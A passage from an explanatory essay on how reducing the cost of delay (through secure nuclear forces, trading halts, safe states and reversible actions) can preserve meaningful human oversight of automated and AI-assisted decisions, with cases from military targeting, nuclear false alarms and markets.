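# Making delay affordable so that people can oversee automated decisions

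## Why does time pressure push people out of automated decisions?

Human oversight of an automated decision is a person's real ability to understand, change or stop that decision before its harm is final. Software now makes or proposes decisions in air defence, stock trading and the running of power plants. AI agents (AI models that act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages) now do the same in ordinary office work. Laws and company policies usually put a person formally in charge, but that person may have only seconds to act, or nothing to do but click, because the machine is fast and waiting for a human means losing money, equipment or lives. One response is to train the overseers better. Another is to reduce the losses that waiting causes, and people in several fields have worked on that for decades. Military planners built nuclear forces that could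 survive a first attack, exchanges introduced trading halts, engineers designed machines that could fall back to a safe state, and software designers made actions reversible or held them until someone approved.

The pressure on an overseer depends on the decision window and the cost of delay. The decision window runs from when the overseer learns a decision is needed until deciding no longer helps. The cost of delay is the loss from waiting a given time before acting, whether or not the action is a good one. Suppose an online shop's database fails and an AI agent proposes a repair. The shop's cost of delay is the sales it steadily loses while offline, whether the repair is sound or would wipe the order records. The shop has no sharp deadline, but an air-defence crew does, because an interceptor fired after the missile has landed is useless. The crew's cost of delay stays low for a while,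 then jumps to the loss of everything they were defending.

Oversight takes time because it involves several tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the European Union's AI Act expects of an overseer: to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's output even against other evidence), and intervene or override where necessary. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), successful oversight depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them and whether the available interventions work. The paper lists available time as one organisational condition among several, which seems to understate its importance, because an error that an engineer would find in an hour with the logs is undetectable to someone with ten seconds.

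The time pressure on people also depends on their role in the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, borrows a distinction from Baum and Laux between a human in the loop, whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, and a human on the loop, who stands outside the process and can correct its output. The process waits for a human in the loop, so each minute of thought adds to the losses from delay. It continues while a human on the loop deliberates, and that person has only until the harm becomes final to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the in-the-loop arrangement the strongest and the slowest, and adds a more distant one, over the loop, in which people set objectives and review aggregate results. This arrangement causes no delay, but reviewers learn of individual harms late.

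### How haste removes the overseer

Time pressure removes oversight by leaving people too little time to judge, leading them to hand authority to the machine in advance, or turning their approval into a formality. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent scarcity, where physics or an opponent limits the time available, from induced scarcity, where an organisation pushes its people to keep pace with the machine.

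Missile warning is one case where time is inherently scarce. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time the state under apparent attack has to detect the launch, rule out a false alarm and decide how to respond. Time is shortest for a government that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles on sensor evidence before any warhead lands. Proponents of AI in early warning argue that faster detection would give leaders more time to think.

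Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster software would save time overall. A detector that tests very well can still raise a rare false alarm, and here one may be enough. Research on adversarial inputs has found that such systems make mistakes a human would easily avoid. They are also opaque, so an officer may be unable to find out why the alarm went off. Someone must therefore check the alarm, which uses up the minutes saved. Faster software changes how the half hour is divided but cannot lengthen it. This argument rests on no measurements, and the balance would depend on how many minutes the software saves and how long the check takes.

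When a decision must be made faster than a person can react, people make it in advance. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) mostly criticises haste in targeting, but he accepts machine speed for missile defence and for intercepting swarms, where seconds determine survival. People then make their decision at activation, and it covers a class of cases that have not yet arisen. Their remaining oversight comes from the limits they set on the system. Amoroso and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants limits on the duration, scope and scale of use, and provision for timely intervention or deactivation. A crew that switches a battery to automatic for ten minutes over open sea keeps far more control than one that leaves it on for a month beside an air route.

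When people must approve a decision but have no time to look for reasons to reject it, their approval becomes a formality. Amoroso and colleagues' example, which they treat as a case of induced scarcity, is Israel's selection of bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Much about this case is disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation from that year, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It also cites an on-the-record statement by Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who told the news site Ynet that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-based system had produced 100 in a day. An anonymous source in the targeting unit described having "no time to delve deep into the target" and being judged by the number of targets. A second +972 investigation, in 2024, concerned Lavender,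 a tool that scores people by their suspected membership of an armed group. Amoroso and colleagues cite a source in that investigation who spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The sources attribute this haste to commanders who rewarded volume, and no weapon's flight time required it.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. It denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists, describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and points to directives that require analysts to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool is Lavender or is built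 on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify terrorists, but it does not establish how long anyone spent on a name, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, also cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without full access to the systems.

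In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war-crimes researcher Elliott (2024) thinks the two accounts are compatible because the army describes how the procedure should work, while the sources describe how it did work in the first weeks. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. From the army's announcements, he calculates a rate of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, with perhaps ten lawyers on duty to assess them. This is weaker evidence than he takes it to be, because that rate leaves nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. +972 Magazine reports an army count of 2,687 targets for the first five days, which implies a slower rate of about 22 an hour. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott beneath the article, also objects that not every target file requires a lawyer's review.

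Nobody disputes that the number of proposals grew, though, and that growth is enough to explain why reviewers run short of time. According to press sources, Lavender marked 37,000 men. Reviewing them takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each it takes about 12,300 hours, or a month for fifty people working eight-hour days. An army can solve this problem by finding fifty people or accepting a shorter list, whereas nobody can extend the time that a missile's flight allows for a decision.

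Talbert describes another problem that extra time alone would not fix. Software that ranks targets can filter out alternatives before a commander sees them, leaving only one option to approve. Concern about this has grown as such software has come into use. The Pentagon relied on an AI-powered program, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reaches a similar conclusion outside the military, that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

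### When waiting pays

Whether to wait for a reviewer comes down to a comparison of two expected losses. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, q the chance that review catches the error, and C the cost of the delay. Acting at once loses p × L on average. Waiting loses C for certain, plus p × (1 − q) × L for the errors that slip past the reviewer. Subtract the second total from the first, and waiting pays when

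p × q × L > C

The rule leaves out the reviewer's pay and wrongful vetoes, where a reviewer blocks a sound action. Both belong on the right-hand side with C, and either one can reverse the answer if reviewers are expensive or too quick to veto.

Suppose that 2% of such repairs to the shop's database are wrong (p = 0.02), that an engineer who reviews a wrong one catches it 60% of the time (q = 0.6), and that a wrong one that goes through destroys records worth $1,000,000. Review is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $12,000. If the shop loses $500 a minute while it waits, the break-even point is 24 minutes, so a 10-minute wait, which costs $5,000, is worthwhile, but a 60-minute wait, which costs $30,000, is not. If the shop loses only $50 a minute, perhaps because a standby site keeps taking most of the orders, the break-even point rises to four hours, and the 60-minute wait is worthwhile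 because it costs only $3,000.

At $500 a minute, the hour-long review costs $30,000 in delay, while even an engineer who caught every error would save only $20,000 on average. Once delay costs more than a perfect reviewer could save, no improvement in skill makes the wait worthwhile. This is the main reason to work on reducing the cost of delay as well as on improving the reviewers' skills.

Speeding up the review doesn't solve the problem either if q falls as a result. A 20-second glance costs the shop about $167, which is wasted if the engineer can't catch anything in that time. A 10-minute review at $500 a minute needs a q of at least 0.25 to break even. How much q rises with extra minutes is an empirical question, and the answer depends as much on the limits of human judgement as on the time available.

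The rule also gives a reason to reserve review for decisions with larger possible losses. With p and q as before, a 10-minute wait at $500 a minute costs more than it is expected to save once the possible loss drops below about $417,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar approach, with a person in the loop only for decisions above a certain value or those affecting vulnerable people, and looser monitoring for the rest. Talbert likewise wants deliberate friction at decisions with irreversible consequences and machine speed elsewhere in the chain.

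The rule gives different results for the two military cases. It gives no usable number for missile warning, because L is enormous, C is also enormous for a government that fears losing its weapons on the ground, and nobody has a trustworthy p. Target approval looks different, at least on the critics' figures. The 2024 investigation put Lavender's errors at about 10% of cases, which would be a high p for a decision with lives at stake. Elliott argues that many of the targets in the first week were not urgent, since Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza then and the main threat was rocket fire. If he is right, C was small for those targets, and the benefit of a longer review would have been many times greater than the harm from delay. The army disputes these premises, but the case shows how an organisation can treat delay as ruinous when it mostly threatens the organisation's output figures.

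### What an irreversible step gives away

Economists reached a related result by studying whether to clear a forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible actions whose benefits are uncertain. If more information will arrive over time, waiting has a value that the usual cost-benefit comparison leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and many later writers just call it option value.

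Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. An owner decides in the first period whether to develop a tract of land, and development now locks in development later. At the start of the second period the true benefits come to light. An owner who has held off can then pick whichever use has turned out better. An owner who has held off but ignores the coming information picks, in advance, whichever use looks better on average. Option value is the difference between these two expected results:

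E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

Here X and Y are the uncertain later benefits of developing and of preserving, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can always make the choice they would have made before.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives example payoffs for preserving or clearing a forest. Preserving it for good yields 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Waiting one period and then clearing it yields 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing at once yields 200, the usual comparison favours clearing at once, because preserving for good is worth only 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230 on average, because the owner can preserve the forest if it proves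 valuable, for 320, and clear it if it does not, for 140. The option value is 40 by Fisher's measure, which is the gain over preserving without regard to what one might learn, and 30 by the OECD's, which is the gain over the best immediate commitment. By either measure, the owner should wait.

The decision rule for review uses the same calculation. The proposed action is to clear the forest at once, which is wrong half the time (p = 0.5). Waiting is certain to reveal whether the forest is valuable (q = 1). Clearing a forest that proves valuable loses 180 (L = 320 − 140), and delay costs 60 (C = 200 − 140). So p × q × L is 90, which exceeds C by the same 30.

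But someone who waits gains nothing unless they learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in the original model, information arrives with time whatever the owner does. Reviewers of automated decisions can seldom rely on this. If a shop pauses a repair for an hour, it learns nothing unless someone reads the logs. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where a government that postpones emission cuts avoids spending it could never recover but lets warming build up. The value of waiting is also not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, it mattered considerably less to the decision than getting the ordinary valuations right.

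Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back as a secondary forest with a different ecology, and a wiped database may be restored from last night's copy, without the changes made since. Designers can make actions easier to reverse and reduce the losses caused by waiting.

Surviving reserves, common halts and safe states all lower C. A government whose nuclear weapons can survive a first attack can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. When a trading halt stops every participant at once, none of them has to fear that others will trade while they think. A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay for some time without doing or suffering serious harm, so an operator can put the machine in that state while people decide.

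Undo lets the action go ahead at once and lowers L, because a person who finds a mistake afterwards can reverse it. If the shop could recover its records for $50,000, review before the repair would be worth $600 instead of $12,000, and the engineer could sensibly let the agent act first and check its work afterwards. In a staged commit, the agent prepares the whole repair while the engineer reads along, and only the last step waits for approval. If the preparation takes eight minutes, a ten-minute review delays the shop by two minutes.

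## How did protected nuclear forces give leaders time to wait?

Nuclear planners had less time to respond to an attack from the late 1950s, when missiles that arrived in half an hour started to replace bombers that took many hours. Their main solution was a secure retaliatory force, meaning nuclear weapons and command links that could survive an attack and still be used to respond. A government with such a force can absorb an attack before deciding on retaliation, so it does not have to act on a radar signal that may be false. The United States and the Soviet Union both spent heavily on these forces, but they also kept the means to launch on warning.

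### How many minutes a leader has

American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile, half its flight time. In the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of a launch roughly doubled that. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) uses estimates by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the land-based Minuteman missile who became a persistent critic of launching on warning. By his estimates, about 20 minutes remain once the warning centre has briefed the president. Sending the order and firing the missiles takes five to ten of those minutes, which leaves perhaps ten for the decision.

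A submarine near the coast can shorten even that. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, describes a 1981 Pentagon study of how the command system would perform. Its analysts assumed 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the first attacks on command posts and communications. They found no combination of equipment and procedures that left enough time to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

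These limits matter only to a leader who must fire before the warheads land. If a country keeps all its missiles at known, unprotected bases, its leader can think for ten minutes after an alarm without losing any of them. Waiting thirty minutes would mean losing the whole force if the alarm is real, but launching on a false alarm would start the war. Strategists call this pressure to launch early "use or lose".

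Now suppose enough of the missiles would survive an attack. A leader who waits loses nothing if no warheads arrive, and if they do arrive, the leader knows the attack is real and can still retaliate. Waiting leads to few extra deaths, because a counter-launch cannot stop warheads already in flight. It could at most destroy weapons the attacker has not yet fired, though that possibility turned out to matter a great deal to military planners.

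### The ability to strike second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that an attacker fears only the weapons that would be left after the attack. Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, was challenging the many Western commentators who thought that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites in the strongest shelters imaginable, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

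Spreading bombers over more bases was not enough to protect them. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a single enemy missile costing $16 million might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

Wohlstetter set out six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear to deter an attack. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile looked very good at surviving. But Wohlstetter expected severe trouble in getting the decision to them, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the centres that sent the orders, and this weakness lasted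 for decades.

Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable forces to a gun duel in a Western, where each man's only reasonable hope of living is to shoot first. Protected forces remove that incentive and also let both sides take precautions against accidents. His example was the "fail-safe" procedure for American bombers, which took off on a serious but ambiguous warning and turned back unless they received a further order to go on. If a bomber's radio failed during a false alarm, the crew came home, whereas a rule to continue unless recalled could have sent that bomber on to start a war. The procedure let leaders commit the bombers in stages. They could not do this with missiles, which nobody can reliably call back, so Wohlstetter expected the decision to fire them to take longer.

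In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. He reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), where it opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be reasoning the same way.

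Schelling's first model of this is simple. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Each side also knows that the other may attack even when it has no good reason to, through irrationality, a mistake or aims that outsiders have misread. Call the chance of that P. A government that attacks gets h if its rival was holding back and 0 otherwise, or (1 − P) × h on average. A government that waits gets 1 if the rival holds back and −h if it does not, or (1 − P) − P × h. Waiting is the better choice as long as

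P < 1 − h

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (h = 0.5), a government can tolerate up to an even chance that its rival will attack without reason. If it is worth nine tenths as much, a risk of just over one in ten makes attacking first the better choice. In this version of the model, fear does not build by degrees, as Schelling had expected, with each side's nervousness adding to the other's. Both sides hold back below the limit, but once the limit is crossed for either side, both attack, because the other can foresee that side's attack. The model assumes that both governments know P and h exactly, which real governments never do, so it is useful for showing the direction of these effects.

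Protected forces reduce the expected value of a surprise attack by making it less likely to succeed. Schelling multiplies h by Q, the chance that an attempted surprise succeeds. When Q is the same for both sides, the limit becomes P < 1 − Q × h. Suppose a successful surprise would be worth more than peace, with h = 1.2. No level of trust keeps the peace if surprise always works, but the limit rises to 0.7 if it works only a quarter of the time. A government can therefore gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, and even by paying for its rival's alarm system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where one should buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford his own.

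He also concluded that if neither side could destroy the other's power to strike back, both would have less need to react quickly to an alarm that might be false.

### Submarines, silos and command posts

Governments protected their forces by hiding some weapons, shielding others and spreading them out. A submarine on patrol survives because the attacker does not know where it is. A missile in a concrete silo survives unless a warhead lands close by, and if the silos are far enough apart, the attacker needs at least one warhead for each.

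Adding missiles makes a force disproportionately harder to destroy, as Schelling's arithmetic shows. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker must fire just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An attacker who wants to win by striking first therefore has to build up far more than the defender does. Schelling took this as a warning that disarmament does not always make a crisis safer.

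He also welcomed submarines, provided that both sides had them. Their early missiles could hit a city but were too inaccurate to destroy a silo, so they could be used to retaliate but not to stop the other side from retaliating. That changed as accuracy improved. According to Blair, the American Trident II missile could have crippled much of the Soviet command system.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted enough missiles to survive an attack that the United States would not need to launch them quickly. General Bernard Schriever argued for a warning satellite because it would allow launch on warning. According to a witness, McNamara answered furiously that the United States would never do that while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. In August 1962 he ruled against deploying the satellites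 because they were expensive and duplicated other systems, and because he thought hardened silos had made early warning less important.

Command links were harder to protect than weapons. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept a general aboard a flying command post around the clock, and the Navy used aircraft trailing long antennas to reach submerged submarines. A more ambitious project called Sanguine would have buried a network of antennas and transmitters in concrete capsules. Ford reports that as the Soviet Union put more warheads on its missiles, it became doubtful whether any such network could survive a full attack, so the planners gave up.

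### What happened when the alarms were false

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Alarms sounded at several American defence sites (UPI, 2019). A technician had loaded a training tape that simulated a large attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and the warning system sent the data across the nuclear command network. Staff checked with the radar sites, which had detected nothing. Some of them had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive.

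Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by phone at three in the morning that some 250 Soviet missiles were in the air. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when he was told that the alarm was false. The date of the call to Brzezinski is uncertain, and it may have been about a different alarm.

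On 3 June 1980, warning screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* traces the fault to a computer chip and says the absurd sequence alerted operators that the warning was false, but bomber crews were already manning their aircraft by then. Three days later, the computers produced almost identical data. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo to Brzezinski, records that some bomber crews started their engines before the alarm ended.

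The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was more dangerous because relations with the United States were at their lowest in years. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to judge the report, and any missiles would still have been out of range of the ground radars that could confirm or refute it. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him would have weighed his report, so the common claim that he alone prevented a war is exaggerated.

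In January 1995, Russian radar crews tracked a rocket rising off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Moscow in about 15 minutes. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights, but Norway's advance notice had not reached the crews. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, opened his nuclear briefcase for the first time before his officers established that the rocket was harmless. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that he was ever close to a decision.

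People stopped these alarms mostly by comparing them with other evidence: another sensor, the implausible pattern on the screen, or the political situation that week. No account describes an officer reasoning that the country could wait because its submarines were safe. The incidents are therefore consistent with Schelling's argument but don't test it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied American nuclear accidents, has described how such incidents are also hard to learn from, because each one can count as proof that the safeguards work or that luck will run out.

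The influence of politics on these judgements is more worrying. In 1969 a White House analyst preparing notes for Henry Kissinger expected the new warning satellites to give about one false alarm a year. If a leader thinks the chance of a real attack in a normal year is one in a thousand, an alarm is almost certainly false, and the leader would be right to ignore it. In a crisis, the leader might put the chance of attack that week at 10%. The satellite is just as reliable, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm in any one week, but an alarm would now have about an 85% chance of being real. The ability to wait matters most in such a week, because the leader would have good reason to believe an alarm that could still be false.

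### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Soviet leaders particularly feared a strike that would kill them before they could give an order. In response, their engineers built Perimeter, a system that went on duty in 1985 and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on missile communications.

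By these accounts, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, by measuring ground shock, light, radiation and air pressure, and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that flew across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

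Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he died. The argument is reasonable, because the leader no longer has to launch early to make sure his death doesn't prevent retaliation. Submarines alone cannot remove that pressure if nobody is left to give them orders.

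But the leader gains that time by handing over the final decision in advance to a few officers, who may know nothing about how the crisis began. If an accidental nuclear explosion at home coincided with a communications failure, the instruments could wrongly indicate that the government had been destroyed. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could calm Soviet leaders but could not deter American ones. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so the officers in the bunker are the only safeguard. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

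### Why launch on warning survived the submarine

If submarines could retaliate whatever happened on land, the United States had no obvious need to fire its silo-based missiles within minutes. Documents collected by the National Security Archive suggest several reasons why it kept the option to do so, which American officials often call launch under attack.

How much a leader loses by waiting to launch depends on what the weapons are for. If they are meant to punish, waiting loses little, because submarines can still retaliate with devastating force later. But in the 1960s planners assigned Minuteman missiles chiefly to some 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, that they wanted to destroy before the weapons there could be used. Submarines could not make a late strike on a missile site useful, so every minute still mattered for that purpose. In 1979 William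 Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, noticed that even the new launch-under-attack plan would not catch many of the Soviet missiles on the ground, because many of its own missiles would have fallen on empty silos.

Silos were becoming easier to destroy as Soviet missiles gained accuracy and carried more warheads. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran hawk on the American arms-control delegation, saw three options: build a force that could strike first, adopt launch on warning, or move the missiles to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but thought Washington might be forced to adopt it. The Carter administration's defence department accepted it as an interim measure, but not as a substitute for protecting the missiles better. A version limited to Minuteman missiles entered the war plan in October 1979, and during the 1980s planners widened the option to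 include bombers and submarines.

Blair's explanation was that both countries had bought weapons that could survive an attack but neglected the command systems needed to control them afterwards. He estimated that in the early 1970s, at least twice as many American weapons would have survived a Soviet attack as anyone could have controlled. Official policy might allow for waiting until after an attack to retaliate, but staff officers who had to guarantee a given level of damage could not rely on being able to do so. Their procedures and exercises therefore shifted towards launching early, whatever presidents said in public.

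The argument that a government with fragile command links cannot count on riding out an attack is strong, and critics who think Blair exaggerates the fragility have not removed the doubt. But such a government cannot count on launching before the warheads arrive either. In 1981, Pentagon analysts judged the chance that the command system could reliably execute a launch on warning to be "extremely low".

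The best case for keeping the option to launch on warning is that it makes an enemy's attack harder to plan. A Soviet general who hoped to destroy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos had to consider that they might already have been launched. In 1975, RAND analysts advised the United States to develop the capability for its deterrent value, keep quiet about it and never depend on it. Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive took a similar approach, ruling out irrevocable reliance on launch on warning while leaving Soviet planners unsure what would happen.

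Opponents inside the government doubted that the option to launch missiles before an attack landed was useful or safe. Pentagon analysts wrote in 1978 that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The strategist Herman Kahn had already suggested that an enemy might not believe the threat. The deterrence argument also looks weaker once submarines are at sea, because they can inflict terrible retaliation whether or not the silo missiles have been launched. The declassified papers contain the assertion that the option still adds to deterrence, but the excerpts in the collection include no estimate of how much.

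### The dispute over taking missiles off alert

Blair, Sagan and many disarmament groups wanted to make a quick launch physically impossible, so that no leader could carry one out on a false alarm. Proposals for "de-alerting" range from a safety switch inside each silo, which would add minutes, to storing warheads apart from their missiles, which would add hours or days. George H. W. Bush and his counterparts in Moscow took many weapons off alert in 1991, although Ford discounts this as a precedent because neither side still wanted most of those weapons.

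Ford's main objection is that de-alerting could shift the rush to an earlier stage of a crisis. If both sides have put their warheads in storage, each will worry that the other is secretly taking them out again, and whoever finishes first could attack while the other is still unready. He compares this with 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on acting before Russia had finished mobilising, so that one country's precaution pushed the next towards war. Inspection is of limited help because inspectors who can see warheads leaving storage will also set off the race sooner, while if nobody can see them, both sides have reason to cheat. The storage sites would also make attractive targets, and submarines that had to return to port for their warheads would lose the concealment that protects them. Barack Obama had promised as a candidate to take weapons off hair-trigger alert, but his administration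 kept the alert posture in 2010, largely because of this fear of a race.

The objection is decisive against taking all weapons off alert at once, but much weaker against a partial measure. If some submarines stay armed and hidden, a country that wins the race to put its silo missiles back on alert gains little, because it still faces retaliation. Blair similarly wrote that forces already on alert, together with well-protected stored ones, would stabilize a crisis, but he conceded that a rush to put weapons back on alert would be dangerous.

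Ford proposes keeping the launch option but removing the reasons to use it. Above all, he wants command links that would survive an attack, so that leaders could realistically choose to ride it out. He thinks this became easier after the Cold War, because an attacker with fewer warheads can destroy fewer bunkers and antennas. American planners listed about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and 2,500 in Russia ten years later. He also favours missile defences that can stop a small attack, because a leader who saw one incoming missile could then shoot at it and wait. But he admits that a defence able to stop a large attack might tempt its owner to strike first.

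Some of his other measures are modest. American missiles already have default targets in the open ocean in case one is launched by accident. Other writers have suggested a radio-controlled device that would destroy a missile after launch. This would allow a missile strike to be called off, much as bombers can be recalled, but an enemy would try hard to steal the code. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre for sharing warning data. Ford was hopeful about it in 2010, but it never opened.

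### Where the three largest powers stand

The United States still keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles ready to fire within minutes. Its 2022 policy review described a force able to withstand a first attack, and said that the country can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so. On paper, this is close to what Ford recommended. Outsiders cannot check how well the command system would hold up.

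Russia has moved towards openly accepting early launch. In 2018 Vladimir Putin said Russia would answer an attack once its warning system had confirmed it. Russia's published 2020 doctrine listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and a November 2024 revision added mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones across Russia's border. The New START treaty, which had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. The loss of that limit weakens Ford's hope for safer command links, which depended on shrinking arsenals.

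China used to come closest to a pure ride-out posture. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Since about 2020 it has built more than 300 new silos, and it is adding warning satellites and radars. The US Defense Department's annual reports describe a Chinese plan for an "early warning counterstrike", in effect launch on warning, while Beijing maintains that its promise stands. The silos could be there to use up an attacker's warheads, as in Schelling's arithmetic, or to hold missiles that China means to fire before those warheads arrive.

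Governments have begun to promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in November 2024 that the choice should stay with human beings, and the US Congress adopted a similar policy that December. Russia was not a party to any of these statements. Such promises rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but they do not give leaders more time to decide. A president who approved a launch after six minutes with a computer-generated assessment would still be keeping all of them.

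## Do trading halts give people time to think?

A trader in a falling market is under some of the same pressure as a leader whose missiles stand at unprotected bases. Suppose a fund manager holds 100,000 shares that traded at $100 this morning. The price drops to $94 within minutes with no news to explain it, and she wants 15 minutes to find out whether somebody has made a mistake. If the price keeps falling by a dollar every three minutes, waiting costs her $5 a share, or $500,000. Traders who sell at once take the best bids, leaving her the lower ones. Every manager may suspect a mistake and still sell, because none of them can make the others wait.

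A trading halt stops all traders at once. The exchanges keep accepting orders but don't match them until the halt ends, when an auction sets a single price for every trade in a stock. An order that the manager enters in the fourteenth minute gets the same price as one that a computer entered in the first second. She can still lose money, since a share that is worth less will reopen lower, but she no longer gets a worse price because others sold while she was thinking.

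### How the American halts work

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, and trading stopped in places without any plan. Two Chicago exchanges suspended their contracts on shares because more than a fifth of the underlying stocks were not trading in New York, according to the Chicago Fed. Banks hesitated to lend because they could not tell whether the clearing houses, which guarantee payment between traders, were still solvent. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady recommended planned halts, or circuit breakers. It also recognised, as Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, that the markets in stocks and stock-index futures (contracts on the index's later value) would have to stop together, because traders shut out of one would move to the other.

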